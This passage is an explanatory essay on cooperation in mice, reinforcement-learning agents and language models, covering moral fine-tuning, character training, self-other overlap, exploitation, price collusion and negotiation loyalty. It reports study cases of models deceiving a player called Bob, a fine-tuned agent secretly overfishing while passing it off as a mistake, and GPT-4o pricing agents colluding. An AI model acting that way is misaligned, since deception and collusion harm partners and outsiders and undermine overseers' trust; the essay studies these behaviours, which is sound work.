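While the mice worked, the researchers recorded activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in social decisions. Some neurons responded to successful attempts and others to failed ones, and the region's activity reflected where the partner was. Mice whose activity reflected the partner's location more strongly coordinated better. When the researchers silenced the region, the mice coordinated less often and less precisely, which is good evidence that the region contributes to coordination.

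The artificial agents were recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. They moved around a simulated space and had to act within a set time of each other to earn a reward. They too learned to wait when the partner was far away. Training strengthened the information about the partner in their networks, and some artificial neurons came to signal "hold" or "proceed". Disrupting these neurons made the agents coordinate less well.

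Jiang and colleagues suggest that such features may be fundamental requirements for any intelligent system that cooperates in real time. The task itself may explain much of the similarity, because no agent can reliably act at the same moment as a partner without some information about the partner and some way to hold back. An agent timing its step onto a moving platform would need much the same abilities. Training agents with a platform in place of the partner would show how much of the similarity is social.

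Neither the mice nor the artificial agents had to be altruistic to cooperate. A successful attempt rewarded both partners at once, and a mouse that refused to coordinate got no water, so even a mouse that cared only about its own thirst had reason to wait for the other. The task isn't a social dilemma, because neither partner can gain by defecting.

Another control comes closer to testing whether the mice cared about their partners. One mouse could get water by poking alone, but its partner got water only if the two coordinated. The first mouse could have helped by waiting briefly, yet the pairs coordinated much less than when both mice needed to. Jiang and colleagues used this condition to rule out copying. It is weak evidence about motives because the first mouse may not have known that its partner depended on it. A better test would first let each mouse experience both roles. The same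 test would be easy to run on the artificial agents, but they would probably stop waiting too, since their training rewarded them only for their own success.

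## Cooperation as a design goal for language models

Reinforcement-learning agents usually learn to cooperate in a single game, where researchers choose the reward. A language model may negotiate a refund one day and work on a software project with another company's agent the next, so its developer can't write a separate reward for every situation.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research on this broader problem, aimed at helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper groups the necessary abilities under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrates them with self-driving cars. Suppose car A wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic and car B could make room. B has to understand what A is trying to do, and A has to signal it. B will make room only if A won't then stay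 in B's lane, so A needs a way to commit to moving on. Institutions such as traffic rules or congestion charges can help drivers cooperate even if they will never meet again.

### Skill and disposition

An agent can have all these skills without being cooperative. A con artist, for example, understands her victims, communicates well and makes promises they believe. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Knowing someone's weaknesses helps an agent coerce them, and an agent that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats too. Only an agent with a cooperative disposition will reliably use such skills for joint benefit.

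Language models can also have the skill to cooperate without the disposition, or the reverse. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to cooperate but did it poorly, while o3 was capable of cooperating but unwilling. Small payments for sharing helped o3, but may not have made it more cooperative by disposition.

The simplest way to give a language model a disposition is to describe it in the prompt. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, roles such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless equities trader. The model gave away more and cooperated more in the altruistic and cooperative roles than in the selfish and competitive ones, although the data convincingly supported only three of the study's ten hypotheses. But anyone who can edit the prompt can change the role, so a developer who wants a lasting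 disposition has to change the model itself.

### Training on moral rewards

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a narrower task. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points, and mutual defection earned each 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the other got 0. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" and didn't mention cooperation. The partner played tit-for-tat.

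| What the training rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect |
| A rule: lose 3 for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated | To keep the rule almost always, and to cooperate in general |
| Its own points plus its partner's | To cooperate |
| Its own points, with the rule | To cooperate about half the time, and to avoid breaking the rule |

The selfish model did badly even at maximizing its own payoff. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, while steady defection soon earns only 1. The model presumably didn't learn to cooperate because its training scored each move by its immediate payoff.

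The rewards also differ in what they favour when the partner defects. In that case, the two players together get 4 points if the model cooperates and 2 if it also defects. The joint reward therefore favours cooperating with everyone, even though the defector takes all 4 points. Under the combined reward, the model's best reply to each move is the one tit-for-tat would make. Defecting against a partner that has just cooperated gains 1 point but incurs a 3-point penalty, so the model should cooperate. After a defection there is no penalty, so it should defect.

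Tennant and colleagues next tested the models on other games, with new labels and a partner that moved at random. The model trained on the rule still almost never defected after its partner cooperated, and mostly defected after its partner defected. The model trained on joint points cooperated regardless of the partner's move or the game, which was a mistake in a game where both players do best by defecting. It had been rewarded for the total, but had apparently learned to cooperate, which raises the total in the prisoner's dilemma. Hughes and colleagues' "guilty" agents may similarly have learned a habit of cleaning.

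The model's behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2". The main test used new labels, "action3" and "action4", but cooperating still had the lower number, so a model that had learned to prefer the lower number would have passed. *MoralReason* (2025) also objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the moral lesson generalises. The experiment shows that a moral reward can change a model's strategy, and even largely undo earlier selfish training, but it is much weaker evidence that the model learned a moral principle.

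Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on worked solutions to games instead of rewards. One version cared only about its own payoff. The other gave some weight to a question associated with Immanuel Kant: what would happen if everyone did this? In a formula that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed in 2013, a player who gives this question a weight k values a move at

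(1 − k) × (payoff given the partner's actual move) + k × (payoff if the partner made the same move).

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to the player and defecting is worth 5 − 4k, so she cooperates if k is above 1/2. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 3k and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates if k is above 1/3. A player with k above 1/2 therefore cooperates with everyone, including people who take advantage of her.

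Fine-tuning gave the two versions of GPT-4o distinct strategies that were more consistent than the original model's, which tended to cooperate too much and ignore incentives. It is less clear whether they had learned the formula, as their behaviour in a pricing game shows below.

### Written principles and character training

Developers can also describe the character they want in writing. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document about the values and judgement it hopes Claude will have. Anthropic uses this document in training. In 2024, it had described a related method called character training, in which the model writes several replies to a message and ranks them by how well they fit a desired character. Further training makes replies like the highly ranked ones more likely.

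The constitution asks Claude to apply the same values to AI agents as to people in similar roles, while allowing for the differences between them. Claude should treat instructions from agents it doesn't work for as information, which it has no duty to obey. It should be courteous to these agents if they are courteous too, and may be suspicious of those that show ill intent, which is a form of conditional cooperation. It also shouldn't collude with other AI systems, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour.

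Some evidence suggests that Claude models behave this way. They cooperated more than other companies' models in Affonso's games, and Claude Fable 5.1 made sacrifices for nearly every partner in Perrault and Wilder's simulated economy. But both studies tested finished models, so they can't show what the constitution contributed. To find out, Anthropic could train two otherwise identical models, one without the constitution's passages on other agents, and compare how they treat partners.

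In 2025 Sharan Maiya and colleagues published an open version of character training and tried it on small models. It was harder to make the models drop a trained character than one set by a prompt. However, the characters had traits such as humour and sarcasm, which do not require a model to give anything up.

A model's description of its own character is not enough to show how it will behave. Andric asked 24 models to rate their own altruism, and their ratings averaged 77.5% of the maximum. The same models picked the altruistic option in 65.6% of forced choices. The gap between these percentages means little because they measure different things. More importantly, models with higher self-ratings weren't reliably more altruistic in their choices, though with only 24 models a moderate link could have gone undetected.

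### Making self and other overlap

Cialdini and colleagues found that people help more when they feel at one with the person in need. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) try to create something similar in a language model. They cite research on people who have performed extreme acts of altruism, whose brains respond to their own and others' distress in unusually similar ways. They reason that deceiving Bob should be harder for a model that processes "Bob" much as it processes "you".

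The training used pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an item and suggests a room to itself, while in the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model suggests a room to Bob. Training adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference between its internal activity at one layer on the first prompt (A_self) and on the second (A_other).

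In the main test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want an expensive object. Bob asks which room the expensive object is in, and the model deceives him if it names the room with the cheap object. The last column shows a different story, in which the model and Bob compete in a treasure hunt.

| Share of deceptive answers | Before training | Told to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training |
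|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 73% | 17% | Almost 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |

Before training, all three models deceived Bob in nearly every treasure hunt. Training stopped the two larger models from doing this but didn't change Mistral's behavior. After training, the models could still tell themselves and Bob apart. When Bob and the model had each seen an object in a different place, the model correctly said where Bob thought it was in at least 95% of cases.

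The results are impressive for such simple training, but they concern deception, and a model could tell Bob the truth without aiming to help him. The training prompts were also almost the same as the question in the main test. A model trying to get the expensive object would choose the room containing it for itself, so training it to treat Bob's question similarly may just have taught it to give Bob the same answer. The transfer to treasure hunts suggests that the larger models learned something a little broader.

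*Artificial Empathy* (2026) calls the method "primarily intuition-driven" and notes that it depends on correctly locating the model's representations of itself and others. Even if the method locates them perfectly, overlap between them isn't the same as care. Someone who gives a diabetic friend cake because she would like it herself treats him as herself but helps him badly. A better test of helping would give Bob a need that the model doesn't share and check whether the model meets it.

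### What models read about their users

A developer might also change a model's disposition by accident. Companies and journalists publish accounts of how people use AI, and later models train on these accounts. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested whether such accounts change how a model treats people.

Kumar and colleagues generated four sets of about 12,000 documents covering the same 1,625 uses of AI. The sets differed in users' main motive, which was to help others, to exploit others, to advance their own legitimate goals or just to finish the task. For example, researchers who ask an AI for a literature review want to make findings accessible to the public in one set, and to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders in another. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on each set.

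In a trust game, the model could send up to $10 to another player, whose record from ten earlier exchanges it could see.

| Average amount sent | Model that read about helpful users | Model that read about exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| To a person with a generous record | About $8.60 | $7.30 |
| To an AI user with the same generous record | About $8.60 | $3.70 |
| To a person with an exploitative record | $4.30 | $0.08 |
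| To a random device with the same exploitative record | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The model that had read about exploitative users distrusted people rather than being cautious with money in general, since it sent most of its $10 to a device whose record was as bad as the person's. Among people with good records, it especially distrusted AI users. The other model was arguably too trusting, since it sent $4.30 to a person after seeing ten exploitative exchanges. That is even harder to justify given that it sent nothing after seeing three.

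The models also shared a simulated lake. Five agents each decide how much to catch every month, and the remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100. Groups of five agents without the special reading sustained the fishery for all 12 months in each of five runs. Replacing one of them with an agent that had read about exploitative users made the fishery collapse in all 15 runs, after 3.7 months on average. In one run, this agent agreed to a limit of 10 tons but privately planned to catch 12, reasoning that the excess would look like a mistake, and then apologised for it.

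An agent fine-tuned on text about helpful users did little harm in the same position, and 14 of 15 groups lasted the year. But when all five agents had this fine-tuning, only 6 of 15 groups lasted, and they managed the lake no better than groups of the original model. The fine-tuning may have damaged some of the models' skills, since it caused formatting errors that a short repair procedure didn't fully remove.

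Kumar and colleagues attribute the results to the models' expectations about other people, but distrust alone doesn't explain every result. A model that distrusts its users should refuse more of their harmful requests, yet the model trained on documents about exploitative users helped with malicious requests more than the original did. It may have learned that exploiting others is normal and acted the same way. It still ruined the fishery when the researchers regenerated its documents with descriptions of AI assistants' behaviour suppressed, but the new documents were also full of people behaving badly, so it could have learned exploitation from them.

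Even when such documents made up 1% of the fine-tuning text, the model endorsed their claims about users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. Fine-tuning was a short final round of training, so this doesn't show what the same share would do in the much larger body of text used for pretraining. Most of the main results also held for a second open model, OLMo, though some details of the trust game results differed.

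### Machines that care

Some researchers doubt that cooperative behaviour is enough and want AI systems to care about people. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues warned in *Science Robotics* in 2023 that a machine able to read people's feelings but not be moved by them would resemble a human sociopath. They propose giving artificial agents a kind of vulnerability, in the form of an internal state to protect, much as an animal has to maintain its temperature and energy. Such an agent would learn to respond to harm to others through its own sense of harm.

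In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested a simple version of this idea with reinforcement-learning agents that had to maintain their own energy. The agents learned to help only when a partner's distress also worsened their own state. Being able to observe the partner's state was not enough.

An agent like this is like Hobbes giving alms to relieve his own discomfort. Batson's experiment suggests a follow-up test in which the agent gets a switch that disconnects its state from its partner's. If it uses the switch and leaves its partner hungry, it was protecting its own state all along. An agent trained only to improve its own state would probably learn to use the switch whenever that was easier than sharing food.

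Readers can easily mistake a language model's empathetic wording for empathy. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found that researchers could read the category of a speaker's emotion from the middle layers of a small Llama model with 64% accuracy, but that the model's replies only partly matched that emotion, especially when it was negative. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) built a probe, a measure computed from a model's internal activity, whose readings rose with human ratings of empathy. But the readings were all negative, and the paper suggests that the probe may therefore measure an "absence of task focus". If so, it might give similar scores to a model that neglects its task to comfort someone and a model that has merely lost track of the task. It is also unclear what exactly the features that Zhang and colleagues used to steer giving represent.

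The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a more ambitious proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, which was to build something like maternal instincts into AI. He expects AI systems to become much more intelligent than people, and said the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He acknowledged that he didn't know how developers could build such instincts.

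The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed, and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her concern is serious, because a mother responds to her baby's cries but also decides where it sleeps and what it may touch. Babies outgrow this control, but people who depended on a much more intelligent machine might never outgrow it. The evolutionary basis of the analogy is also weak, because kin selection favours a mother's care for her own young, and a machine is not related to its users.

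Hinton's defenders can reply that adoptive parents love children who don't share their genes, so care doesn't require kinship once the motive exists. That answers the objection about kinship but not the one about control. A machine would have to want what is good for people and also let them make most of the decisions about it. No experiment has yet come close to testing whether training can produce both, and a model that talks like a loving parent would not be evidence that it can.

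### Exploiting a cooperative machine

People may take advantage of machines that cooperate unconditionally. In 2021 Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported experiments in which people played one-round games with humans or AI agents. Participants expected the AI agents to be about as cooperative as humans, but cooperated less with the AI agents. A follow-up published in 2025 found that people in the United States exploited AI agents more than humans, while people in Japan treated the two similarly. The tendency to exploit machines therefore varies between countries, but a developer can't count on every user to be considerate.

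An agent that gives in to every demand harms the person it represents. If it negotiates rent, for example, the tenant loses money each month. The problem is worse when many agents are copies of the same model, because a landlord who finds a sentence that makes one agent give in can use it on thousands of others. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged language models to cooperate but could also make them easier for selfish agents to exploit.

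Conditional cooperation partly addresses this objection. Tennant and colleagues' rule requires the agent to remember only one move and does not penalize it for defecting against a partner that has just defected, so the agent can stop cooperating with someone who keeps defecting. But Karpus's participants played single rounds, with no earlier move to respond to. With strangers, a conditional cooperator needs information about how they have treated others, and Kumar and colleagues' trusting model shows that an agent can have this information and use it badly.

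Many people would also be uneasy about machines that retaliate against humans. But an agent doesn't have to punish anyone. Some client fish leave when a cleaner wrasse cheats, and an agent can similarly end a negotiation or ask its user before conceding more.

### Collusion

Agents that cooperate well with each other can harm everyone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists collusion as one of three main ways groups of agents can fail, along with conflict and miscoordination. The pricing software at German petrol stations and the agents that attacked Hugging Face are examples of harmful cooperation outside the laboratory. Dafoe and colleagues point out that societies forbid many kinds of cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam, because they can harm others.

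Lu and colleagues tested whether their fine-tuned models would collude in a scenario where two firms repeatedly set prices. The competitive price is the one at which neither firm gains by changing its own price alone.

| | Prompt that implicitly encourages collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive price |
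| Selfish version | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
| Kantian version | Above the competitive price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

The original model, which cooperated too readily in the other games, also charged customers the most. A developer who had measured only how well each of the three models treated its partner might have rated this one the nicest.

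The Kantian version's low prices are good for customers but hard to explain. Both firms earn more if they both charge the monopoly price than if they compete, so a firm that sets its price as if its rival would do the same should charge more than a selfish firm would. The fine-tuning seems to have taught this version something other than the formula, perhaps a general association between morality and restraint. The result is encouraging, but developers can't predict when a model will stop treating outsiders well if they don't know why it does so.

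The best reply to the collusion objection is that a cooperative disposition should extend to the people whom the cooperation harms. This is difficult in practice because those people are usually absent. A customer doesn't take part in the exchange between two pricing agents, and the agents' prompts may not mention her. Developers can't rely on the agents alone to account for such people, so someone also has to check what groups of agents do.

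### Loyalty to the user

A model that gives everyone's interests equal weight may represent a user poorly in a negotiation. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $1,000 for a bicycle and the seller will accept as little as $800. Any price in that range gives the two a total gain of $200. The buyer wants an agent that will try for $800, but an agent that cares only about the total has no reason to bargain for the buyer, and one that wants equal gains will settle at $900.

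Lu and colleagues found a related problem when they asked the models about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people. The original GPT-4o's answers consistently favoured others over itself, even when the personal stakes were high. The selfish version became less willing to buy such a car when family members were at risk, which is closer to what many buyers would want.

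Tennant and colleagues' method creates this conflict during training by prompting the model to choose the move that would earn the most points, then rewarding it for something else. This is harmless in a game, but a person who asks an agent to get the best price wants it to do so.

Human professions have a partial solution. A lawyer, for example, must be honest with the other side but doesn't argue its case. Anthropic's constitution takes a similar approach to negotiations, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing its interests. The buyer's agent could therefore bargain hard for $800 and keep her limit private, but it shouldn't invent a rival offer. This gives up some of the equality that the most altruistic agent would seek, but it lets each person trust their own agent, and people would probably stop using agents they couldn't trust.

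### Rules, contracts and reputation

Institutions can make cooperation worthwhile for agents of any character. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, a contract that fines defectors more than 2 points makes cooperating the better choice for each player, even if neither cares about the other. Defecting then earns less than 3 points against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector, while cooperating earns 3 and 0.

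Some institutions encourage honesty or cooperation without fines. In one kind of auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A buyer who values a painting at $100 can't do better than to bid $100. Bidding less may lose her the painting at a price she would gladly have paid, and bidding more may make her pay more than it is worth to her. Dafoe and colleagues also describe file-sharing networks that slow service for users who don't share, and reputation systems in which a good reputation acts as collateral, because an agent that cheats loses it.

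These arrangements have practical advantages over character. A shop can't inspect the training of every agent that contacts it, but it can require a deposit. It can also change its rules in a day, while changing an agent's character requires more training and testing.

Penalties for defection are hard to enforce against AI agents. If a contract's enforcers detect only one defection in ten, the fine has to be above 20 points for the expected penalty to exceed 2 points. A program doesn't own anything, so its operator has to pay the fine, and the operator may be hard to find. An agent can also escape its old reputation by taking a new name. Existing rules don't cover some new kinds of harm, and nobody will go to court over very small ones.

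Institutions therefore protect people better in frequent, visible dealings between strangers, such as online sales. Character matters more when nobody is watching or the situation is new. It also affects whether institutions survive, because skilled agents that treat every rule as an obstacle will keep looking for ways around it.

### What a trained disposition should do

A model that cooperates in the game it trained on may only be responding to a label, repeating a habit or playing a role. The following tests would help distinguish these from a cooperative disposition that people could rely on.

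| What the tester changes | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The wording or labels, with the same payoffs | Make the same choice |
| The partner: a human, a copy or another company's model, with the same record and needs | Give each similar treatment, unless its user has a good reason to prefer one |
| The stakes | Help less if helping becomes very costly, but stay honest and keep its promises |
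| The model version | Pass the same tests again before it replaces the old version |
| Who pays for the cooperation | Refuse to join in if outsiders would suffer serious harm |
| Instructions from the people responsible for it | Stop when they say so, even if its partner loses by it |

The third test doesn't require unlimited sacrifice. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, agents stopped doing favours when they had only four turns for their own work. Stopping would be acceptable if the agent told its partner it couldn't help, but not if it had promised to.

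The first and last requirements can conflict, because an instruction also changes the prompt's wording. A model that cooperated in the same way regardless of the prompt would ignore a user who had good reason to want a tougher negotiator, while one that adopted any requested attitude would have no disposition of its own. Developers therefore have to decide which parts of the behaviour a user may change. It seems reasonable to let a user decide how hard an agent bargains and whom it helps first, but not whether it deceives the other side or harms people outside the deal.
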